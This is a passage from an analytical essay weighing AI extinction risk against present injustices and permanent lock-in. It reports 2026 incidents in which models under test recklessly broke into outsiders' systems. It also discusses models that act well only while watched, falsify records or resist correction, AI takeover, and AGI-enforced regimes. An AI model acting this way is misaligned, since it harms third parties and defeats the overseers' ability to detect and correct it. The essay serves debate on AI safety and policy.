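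One defender of the book suggests a more practical test. If the gradual approach works, developers should already be able to get failures such as deleting whole codebases or encouraging psychosis close to zero on tasks within current models' abilities. Until they can, it is hard to be confident that they will manage harder cases. Another commenter dislikes even this standard, because a falling failure rate will look like progress whether or not the underlying problem has changed.

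### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test entered outsiders' computer systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

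Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own tests. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In this case and the first three, the models ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do.

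People who expect smaller failures to come first can fairly cite these incidents as evidence. The failures were visible and far from fatal, and they led to an investigation. The diagnosis also improved. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reported that in July Anthropic blamed the testing environment. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

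*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that three rival companies depended on the same supplier, so they were not three independent chances to catch a mistake. In terms of pathways and barriers, one weakness had opened several barriers.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and that the agents missed the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, if each incident counts as one transcript. At that rate, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no break-in. These were probably not the only failures worth studying, since Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and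 outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

Some of what the companies learned should carry over to more capable systems. Better isolation of test environments helps with any model, at least until a model can break out. A stronger model could easily be reckless about whether a target is real too, and developers now know to test for that.

Other parts of the lesson may not apply to a system that can prevent correction. Investigators reconstructed the incidents from transcripts of models that weren't hiding anything, and people could then cut off the models' access. Such a system might falsify its records or keep its access, and then the same investigation would fail.

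These models treated real systems as part of a simulation, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a model that correctly recognises a test and behaves well until it ends. Fixing the first problem doesn't fix the second and might make it worse, because a model trained to notice when its surroundings are real may also get better at noticing when they aren't.

### Resilience instead of special prevention

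The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and they expect that people can keep control of it along the way. They think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source.

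Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences outside the AI model. A request for help with a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, for instance, but an email provider can look for fraud. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting it to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The testing vendor that the companies shared in 2026 is a modest example of such a point of failure.

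Many of their resilience measures would also make extinction less likely, so people who worry mainly about extinction have good reason to support them. Kraus suggests that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would remove steps the AI takes in the book's takeover story. He adds that an AI seeking control might face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents.

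The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend works only if people are left to respond and have enough control to do so effectively. It can stop a failure from growing into a catastrophe, but it can't help after extinction or a permanent takeover. Their case for relying on it therefore depends on the forecast that AI will stay controllable. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can show that it is low enough to ignore. Price's principle supports taking the danger seriously despite this uncertainty, but it doesn't establish which precautions are worth their drawbacks, and a treaty against superintelligence needs a much stronger argument than a research programme does.

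The two approaches conflict most directly over whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access, partly because defenders can then use and study the same systems as attackers. People focused on prevention point out that a company can withdraw a product but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Wide access may well be the safer choice for a model that could at worst help with fraud. But if a model might be able to resist correction, publishing its weights would remove the most obvious way of stopping it.

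## The reply that present injustices are already severe

The argument from learning is about what people could still do after a failure, but critics in AI ethics often begin with people who have already lived through one. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had matched her to the wrong face. She had contractions in the holding cell. Three years earlier, the same department had arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a similar mistake. Both arrests would count as personal and endurable on Bostrom's grid, but someone who had been held in that cell might well find the classification irrelevant.

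The reply combines several arguments, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

### Killing slowly

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, describes both arrests in an interview with Syed, *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*. She calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded", including people wrongly arrested, applicants unfairly screened out by software, and patients who miss out on an organ or adequate insurance. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI as an existential risk, she answered that the "x-risk" she worried about was being excoded. She mentioned autonomous weapons, as well as systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work.

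The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called this slow killing structural violence, meaning harm done by institutions that keep people from meeting basic needs. His example, from 1969, was that a death from tuberculosis counts as violence now that medicine can prevent it, even if nobody meant any harm. He did not count such a death as violence in the eighteenth century, when nobody could have prevented it. Buolamwini applies the idea to software. If a screening system turns a family away from decent housing, they may end up somewhere polluted, with no good food nearby, and die earlier as a result. No single decision would have caused their deaths, and nobody would record them as an AI accident.

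One of the best-studied cases comes from American hospitals, which used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with medical records for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were, and did not use race. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.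 Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients above that score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is good evidence for the mechanism Buolamwini describes, including the appearance of neutrality. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism kills people, because the researchers measured who missed out on help and did not count deaths. It is also hard to say how much of the harm AI caused, since the gap in spending existed before the software. That may not matter to Galtung, who would blame the institution either way, but anyone comparing the risks of AI needs to exclude deaths that would have happened without it.

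The error was also fixable. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%. Buolamwini reports similar progress on facial recognition. She says the American companies that she and her colleagues audited have all cut back to some degree on selling it to the police. These harms are bounded in the sense that people could find, measure and act on them, though that came too late for some of the patients.

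### The lawsuits of 2026

Some of the gravest recent allegations concern chatbots. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Eight more states sued on 14 October, Texas on 23 October and California on 16 November, bringing the total to at least eleven states.

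*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) sets out some of the October claims. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. Because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, their main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented a harmful product as safe.

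OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It says its version for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm and violence. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of under fifteen minutes a day on it. It wants rules for the whole industry, not only for one company.

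A court may reject these allegations, but OpenAI's statistics do little to rebut them, because the statistics describe typical users and the states are complaining about the worst cases. If a product had 500 million users and seriously harmed one in a million, it would harm 500 people, even if it helped nearly everyone else.

### Harm that is certain

Detroit's police have already arrested Robert Williams, so nobody has to estimate the probability of that harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) makes the same argument with examples from education and war. The worst is an American attack that killed scores of schoolgirls in Iran. According to the article, military staff had used an AI tool called Maven to choose targets in minutes instead of hours, and assumed that it would catch any errors. The deaths are certain, although AI is only part of the explanation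 because people chose to rely on the tool.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) used this certainty to argue about priorities. Responding to the extinction statement, they wrote that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent, and that people can reduce them now without a scientific advance. They also asked why anyone would expect society to handle the risks of future AI if it won't do the hard work on present ones.

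Certainty does count for something. It removes one reason for discounting a harm, and it makes progress measurable, as the hospital study shows. But it doesn't settle which work does more good. Count only the eight billion people alive today and ignore all future generations. Research that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million would then save

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-7} = 800\ \text{lives}$$

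in expectation. A programme that was certain to save 1,000 people would do more good than that. It would do much less than research that lowered the chance by one in a million, which would save 8,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and someone might reasonably prefer the programme for that reason. That would be a worry about whether the research works, though, and work on present harms can fail too. A harm can be certain while the remedy is a long shot.

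The argument from urgency has also weakened. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need an advance that nobody could anticipate. That was a fair reading in 2023, but it is much harder to defend after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outsiders' systems during tests.

### What the victims are owed

A careless driver who knocks down a cyclist owes the cyclist compensation, even though the same money would save more lives at a malaria charity. The cyclist has a claim against the driver because of what the driver did, and adding up good and bad outcomes leaves out that claim.

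Much of the anger in the dispute makes more sense as a response to harms that have not been redressed than as a disagreement about total harm. Buolamwini tells Syed that most conversations about governing AI leave out redress, meaning what happens to people after prevention has failed. Detroit eventually provided some in 2024, when it agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone.

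Many people's small claims also do not easily add up to outweigh one person's serious claim. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. By the same reasoning, quicker boarding for millions of air passengers could not justify a system that occasionally put someone like Woodruff in a cell.

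But extinction is much worse than a missed football match. It would kill everyone, so if it were certain, each person would have a complaint at least as serious as Woodruff's. If a lower chance of dying makes a person's complaint proportionally weaker, however, a one-in-a-million chance gives each person only a weak complaint, and on this view we can't add eight billion weak complaints together. Woodruff's complaint might then come first, though surely not if the chance were 10%. So even here, which complaint comes first depends heavily on how likely extinction is.

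Future people are easier to leave out of the comparison. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that human extinction caused by AI would not wrong the people who never exist as a result. That leaves the claims of eight billion people in place of Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives. Jecker and colleagues also draw on sub-Saharan African ethics, in which it may be wrong to sacrifice one member of a community to help many, and which may allow some partiality towards people alive now. But they say this tradition also tends to treat past, present and future generations as a single community. It would be odd for someone who thought that way not to care whether the community continued.

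Who owes a remedy also matters. Williams had a claim against the city of Detroit, and the patients perhaps have one against their hospitals. Neither has much of a claim against a researcher trying to work out how to control a superintelligence. A government could owe compensation to every excoded person in the country and still need a separate programme on extinction.

### Worlds that have already ended

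Some peoples have already lost their world. Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, writes about climate change from this perspective in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi peoples to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, a distance Whyte (2019) puts at about 1,000 miles, and they had to adjust quickly to an entirely different ecosystem and climate. Many people dread that climate change will bring collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of a culture. Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples have already endured all of these under colonialism. He suggests that their ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia.

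Whyte also compares a people's loss of access to a plant or animal that matters to them with the extinction of that species. The plant could still grow elsewhere, but that would be of little use to people who could no longer reach it.

Whyte is not writing about AI, but the usual story of an AI takeover is uncomfortably similar to what he describes. A more powerful newcomer arrives, takes what it wants, and leaves the inhabitants with no say over their future. A Potawatomi reader could fairly answer that this has happened before, and that most people did not treat it as the end of the world.

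Mitchell and Chaudhury, in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’* (2020), make a harsher version of the argument. They object to writing about "the" end of "the" world as a single fate shared by everyone, and accuse many such writers of planning to rebuild existing power structures after a catastrophe. They criticize the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers because they would know how to survive without industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replied that he had meant to hire them, with their consent and for pay.

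Hanson's reading of what he wrote is much more natural, but his refuge does illustrate a better point. If a hundred people emerged from it and their descendants eventually returned to farming and industry, humanity would have survived, but nearly every language, religion and people that exists today would be gone. Someone who values those languages, religions and peoples would lose almost all of them whether humanity died out or survived in this way, and may not see why extinction belongs in a category of its own.

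Bostrom can accept much of this. His examples of terminal harms short of extinction include permanent enslavement and the annihilation of a people, which he notes "happened to several Indian nations".

The Potawatomi, though, have survived. Whyte describes relationships with lost homelands that continue in memory, heritage and philosophy, and he asks how people today can become good ancestors. A people that survives can teach its language to children and go to court for its land. Survival doesn't make up for what it lost, some of which will never come back, but extinction would end those possibilities too. Someone who cares about descendants as much as Whyte does has an especially strong reason to want to avoid extinction.

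### Whose losses count

In 2021 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a lexicon of alternative ways to talk about the technology. In their entry on "existential", *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that researchers and funders in rich countries decide what counts as an existential risk, and so which problems get studied. People in poorer countries already face military, economic and environmental risks from AI that Singh and Vale consider "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance".

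Singh and Vale's explanation of the bias is plausible. Catastrophes draw more attention when they are easy to picture, arrive suddenly and fall within an obvious field of expertise. Toxic waste from discarded electronics meets none of these conditions. Singh and Vale also note that the same hazard can be survivable in a country with strong institutions and deadly in one without them, so a list of threats that ignores vulnerability will tend to reflect the fears of people who are otherwise fairly safe.

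The claim of equivalent magnitude is harder to defend. It rests partly on forecasts, such as the prediction that chatbots would cost many call-centre workers in the Philippines their income. Even if every harm listed were as bad as feared, human extinction would kill the people of the affected countries along with everyone else. The present harms could still be comparable in moral significance, because a harm that one group imposes on another for its own profit can be worse as an injustice than a larger harm that strikes everyone alike.

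A new definition wouldn't settle much either. If everyone agreed to call electronic waste an existential risk, research on it might attract more money, which is part of what Singh and Vale want, but chemists and customs officers would still have to deal with the waste.

### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom's 2002 list of hazards that people have learned to manage includes both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He writes that these events were tragic for the people immediately affected, but that even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. That sentence has probably done as much as any argument to convince critics that his way of thinking is callous.

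The remark is part of Bostrom's argument about trial and error. In the next sentence, he explains that these events were ripples because they did not significantly change the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determine the long-term fate of the species. Jecker and colleagues imagine defenders of longtermism using this passage to call present harms "ethically insignificant" in the big picture, but that phrase is their own, and Bostrom's text does not support it.

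The critics still have reason to object. The Second World War killed something like 70 million people, less than 0.1% of the more than 100 billion who have ever lived. It counts as a ripple only because the total is so large, and any atrocity looks small against a large enough total. Nobody experiences an atrocity at the scale of humankind, either. A survivor of genocide who reads that sentence is told that what happened to their family barely registers on the chosen scale, and they might reasonably conclude that it is the wrong scale for deciding what anyone owes them.

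The remark is also historically doubtful. Whyte quotes an estimate that 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas died because of colonisation. The world had roughly half a billion people in 1500, so that would be about a tenth of humanity, spread over several generations. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the same proportion as its threshold for a catastrophe. On the fate of the species, Bostrom writes in his next paragraphs that the first atomic explosion was the first existential risk people created, and the United States built that bomb to win the Second World War.

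None of this weakens Bostrom's argument about trial and error, which holds without the sentence. The argument depends only on people having survived these disasters and being able to learn from them.

### Two grave problems or one

Two problems can be equally severe and still have little to do with each other. To establish that extinction risk and present injustice are a single problem, critics would need to show that the two share causes or that the same work would fix both.

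The 2026 lawsuits offer some support for this. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the October complaints cover both harm to children and "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and that Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), California accuses the company of endangering the public by developing advanced AI. The states evidently think that OpenAI's habit of releasing models too fast with too little testing causes a range of dangers. But a lawsuit can also combine complaints that have little in common except the defendant, as when a tenant sues a landlord over both a broken lift and a stolen deposit.

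Present injustices and extinction risk need at least partly different remedies. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require an outside expert's approval for new models. An expert with the right skills might catch both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that could escape its developers' control. But solving alignment would not have got Williams his settlement, and neither keeping minors off ChatGPT nor Detroit's new rule on arrests would help prevent a model from escaping.

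The overlap can be larger than that. The Jacobin article also describes an incident in spring 2026, first reported by CNN. An American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. Military aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding operation when officials discovered the error and called it off. Chatbots making things up is an ordinary problem, but here it might have started a war between two nuclear powers. Checking AI-written intelligence before acting on it would protect both the ship's crew and everyone else.

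The view establishes that both problems are grave and partly overlap. Present harms are therefore not a distraction, and preventing extinction does not have an absolute priority that would let a government ignore the people it has already wronged. The view does not refute the claim that a system nobody can correct needs its own methods.

The scope of extinction adds a reason that critics could accept on their own terms. Extinction would also kill the excoded, most of them before they had received any redress. If a few companies in rich countries took that risk, they would be endangering billions of people who had no say in the decision and could expect little of the profit. That would also be an injustice, and a larger one than any the critics have documented so far.

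## The reply that locking in unjust structures is also irreversible

Detroit changed its rules on facial recognition partly because Robert Williams was able to sue the city. If AI ever allowed a government to ignore courts, voters and workers for good, the next person in his position would have no way to change anything. People who care mainly about injustice can therefore accept that irreversibility matters a great deal and still deny that it sets extinction apart. Their argument is short:

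1. Extinction belongs in a special class because nobody could ever undo it.
2. Nobody could ever undo a sufficiently entrenched unjust order either.
3. Therefore such an order belongs in the same class.

Many supporters of separation assert the first premise themselves, so they have to resist the second, which isn't obviously true. Most unjust orders in history have ended, or at least changed a great deal, and anyone making the argument needs a reason to think that AI would make the next one different.

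### Bostrom's other catastrophes

Bostrom, whose work supplies much of the case for separation, already accepts most of this reply's conclusion. In his 2013 paper, he observed that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction, and he added three other classes. All four refer to technological maturity, the point at which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

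| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An AI kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines that feel nothing replace people |
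| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good | Hostile aliens arrive |

"Irremediably" means nobody can feasibly put things right later, and "dismally" means the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had. Bostrom considers the other classes comparably serious to extinction. An unjust world order could count as permanent stagnation if it suppressed new technology, or as flawed realisation if it had the technology but used it badly.

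He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on knowing what a good future looks like. If people are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims, preserving their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value (the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known). Extinction destroys that ability, and so does a regime that nobody outside a small ruling group can influence.

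The agreement has limits, though, because some outcomes that critics would call permanent injustices are not clearly existential catastrophes. Suppose a caste system lasts forever, but even its lowest members live long and contented lives. It might contain most of the value that Bostrom's simplified assumptions count, in which case it would not be dismal. Or suppose a rich and otherwise free world permanently denies one small minority the vote. The scope of that injustice would be local.

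Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, further weakens the distinction between extinction and the lock-in of unjust structures. MacAskill points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the long-term future is therefore judging the quality of that future, much as they would in judging a free world better than a tyranny.

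### How AI could make a regime last

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in the streets, but the special forces they needed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who can refuse orders, workers who can strike, and taxpayers who can hide their money.

AI could remove that dependence by doing the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that people who lose their economic leverage also lose political influence, because governments and companies no longer need to keep them productive or content. It cites an estimate of roughly a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years. That number is only a rough guide, but people could lose influence even if wages didn't fall that far. A government that could replace its army with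 AI would be much harder to overthrow, even if everyone else still had a job.

AI also makes it easier to find opponents before they organise. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and much of what they collected must have gone unread. Software can monitor every call. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a feedback loop in which governments buy surveillance tools and companies use the money and data from these sales to build better ones. Companies then export the tools, so the loop can spread to other countries.

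Even regimes with loyal armies and perfect surveillance have usually had trouble with succession, because dictators die and their heirs want something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address this problem in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution for ever. The rulers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. They give it control of the police and the army, or design the military's own AI systems to obey the constitution. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Whenever they suspect that the working versions have drifted from the original, they reload the original and ask it to check.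 MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

Rulers could use similar methods to preserve people's values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might also choose the preferences of new citizens, most of whom would probably be AI systems. It would then need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

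The remaining threats to such a regime would come from surprises, such as a new weapon, a famine or a foreign army. MacAskill expects these to become rarer. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, disruptive inventions would eventually run out, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. If technology made defence much easier than attack, rivals might not matter, because each power could keep what it had indefinitely.

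Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in once people could no longer be very uncertain about how it will turn out, although they could have been before. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even if someone has the power to change it. For example, a ruler could be able to free everyone tomorrow but never want to. MacAskill thinks such cases are among the most important, and a definition that required change to be impossible would miss them.

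It is very unclear how likely any of this is. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that these events will happen either. He guesses that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, and that most of that third will have nothing to do with extinction or AI takeover. This is one philosopher's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a programme focused only on extinction would miss most of what is at stake for the long term.

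### A century, ten thousand years, and for ever

Let $p$ be the chance that a regime ends in any given year. If $p$ stays constant, the regime lasts $1/p$ years on average:

$$\frac{1}{0.01} = 100\ \text{years} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.0001} = 10{,}000\ \text{years}$$

History suggests that a fairly stable government has a chance $p$ of roughly 1% of ending in any given year (the Soviet Union lasted 69 years). At that rate, a regime has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 years. If $p$ were 0.01%, it would have about a 90% chance. For extinction, $p$ is zero because nobody is left to reverse it.

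Even the 10,000-year regime would cover only a hundred-thousandth of Parfit's billion years. To last a billion years on average, a regime would need to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of ending each year. Bostrom accordingly places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside existential risk in his grid, and someone who looks only at the whole future could regard 10,000 years of oppression as a temporary setback.

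But with a billion people alive at a time, and lives of about a century, $10^{11}$ people would live and die under that regime, about as many as have ever lived. It would be strange to tell any of them that their situation was reversible. The critics have good reason to think that a human lifetime matters more for judging reversibility than the planet's lifetime does.

A constant $p$ is also unrealistic, because rulers can use the time they have to secure more of it. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is very likely to survive for ten years uses them to make sure of the next twenty, then uses those to make sure of the next forty. Suppose that the yearly chance of ending starts at 1% and halves every decade. The chance that the regime never ends is then

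$$0.99^{10} \times 0.995^{10} \times 0.9975^{10} \times \cdots \approx 0.82$$

So the regime has an 82% chance of lasting forever, even though it could be overthrown in any year. Nearly nine-tenths of the chance of its ending falls in the first thirty years. This assumes that the halving never stops, which no engineer could guarantee. But it shows how a regime can become permanent in practice without $p$ ever reaching zero, and why opponents would have to act before they knew whether it was permanent.

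Extinction might be slightly less final for civilisation than it looks. If humanity died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If such replacements were as good as human civilisation, these odds would make preventing extinction about 75% less valuable than it first appears. Bostrom considers a successor species far from certain and doubts it would necessarily have the qualities people value. For anyone who, like Adams, cares about humanity's own projects, a replacement would not make up for the loss.

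### The lock-in that critics describe now

Critics of today's AI usually have in mind a slower kind of lock-in than a dictatorship backed by a robot army. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) examine what happens as companies and governments build AI into farming, energy and other infrastructure. They find that a few companies own most of the important resources, regulation is weak, and earlier investments make later alternatives more expensive. For instance, a utility that builds a gas plant to supply a data centre will want to run the plant for decades. Marginalised communities bear much of the environmental harm, while the benefits go mostly to a few rich actors.

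Schön and colleagues describe some of these effects as potentially irreversible. The most convincing example is the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge. If farmers rely on software until nobody remembers how their grandparents managed the soil, no later reform can bring that knowledge back. Their report doesn't establish how often this happens, since it is based on a literature review and six illustrative interviews.

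Training data can preserve old values too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that AI systems have learned racist and sexist views from their training data and that developers struggle to remove them completely. It includes a thought experiment about powerful AI systems trained in the 1960s. Those systems would have absorbed moral errors that many people then didn't recognise, and there is no reason to think that today's values are free of such errors.

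A model from Google DeepMind shows how this could happen to one person at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as $V$, the assistant's picture of them as $M$, and the values that would suit current conditions as $E$. Without random changes and the influence of friends, their equations are

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + w(E_t - V_t) + \alpha(M_t - V_t)$$

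$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The user learns from experience at rate $w$, the assistant pulls the user back towards its stored picture with strength $\alpha$, and it updates that picture at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up trailing behind them by

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

The user trails twice as far behind as someone without an assistant when $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, and eleven times as far when $\lambda$ is a tenth of $\alpha$. If the assistant never updates, the gap grows without limit. The user may not notice, because the user and the assistant still largely agree.

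This is a model, not a finding about people. There is some evidence that AI can change people's views, but not all of it suggests lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Falling behind isn't always bad. If a country is sliding into dictatorship, the values that suit current conditions may be obedience and silence, and an assistant that keeps reminding its user of older values would do some good.

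Most of these present forms of lock-in are difficult but not impossible to reverse. Governments have broken up monopolies before, and the hospital algorithm that favoured white patients could be fixed. On their own, they aren't in the same class as extinction. They become much more serious when combined with MacAskill's escape velocity, because whoever owns the chips, data and infrastructure when AGI arrives will be in the best position to entrench themselves. Critics who fight concentrated ownership now may therefore be working on an existential risk, even if they dislike the term. The same outcome could also come about if humans gradually lose influence, without anyone seizing power.

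### Could people still revolt?

The main objection is that people living under an unjust order can fight back, while extinction would leave no one to do so. Slavery had lasted for thousands of years, was legal in much of the world, and enriched very powerful people. An observer in 1700 might easily have called it permanent, but reformers and rebels abolished it. If people could end slavery, on this view, they could presumably end whatever unjust order AI helps to create.

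This is a strong reply to anyone who calls an injustice irreversible just because it is old and profitable. But abolition required power as well as good arguments. In Haiti, enslaved people vastly outnumbered the planters and defeated them in war. In the United States, the Union needed soldiers, and about 180,000 Black men served in its army. In Britain, abolitionists could petition Parliament, and the public could boycott slave-grown sugar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists abolition and women's suffrage among the advances that required a shift in power, through social movements, democratic processes or occasionally revolution. It suggests that many of these advances might never have happened if earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement.

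If AI takes away people's leverage, past reform is weak evidence that reform will remain possible. MacAskill makes a related point by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly until it settles into a slot. A long history of upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue once its causes have gone.

However, this answer depends on the forecast behind it being right. A government that replaces its soldiers with machines has to trust those machines. If nobody has solved alignment, the AI that enforces the constitution might misunderstand it or pursue something else, and the rulers could lose power along with everyone else. Permanent rule by people requires AI that is both extremely capable and reliably obedient. Rulers might also fall out with each other before AI meets either condition.

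This reply is awkward for some critics. Whittaker doubts the danger of a takeover partly because people can still unplug the servers. If that stays true, a determined enough crowd could also cut the power to an AI-enforced tyranny. A tyrant would have an advantage, because he could post guards at the data centre, while an AI would first have to get people to guard it. But a critic who thinks that talk of very powerful AI is mostly hype can't also rely on such AI to make injustice permanent. That critic would have to argue from slower kinds of lock-in, which people have a better record of reversing.

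For those who expect very capable AI, the reply shows that extinction isn't the only outcome humanity might never recover from. Permanent tyranny might even be worse, since extinction would at least end the suffering of the people it killed. MacAskill thinks that the sort of person who becomes a world dictator is more likely than most to be sadistic, and might torture enemies for entertainment.

### Which structures are unjust?

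People who disagree about justice can still agree on what would count as human extinction, but they would not agree on what would count as permanent injustice. A socialist might say that permanent private ownership of AI companies would qualify, and a libertarian might say the same of public ownership. Someone who gives great weight to animals might think that a world which farmed them forever was dismally flawed, however well it treated people. Bostrom acknowledges that he defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement.

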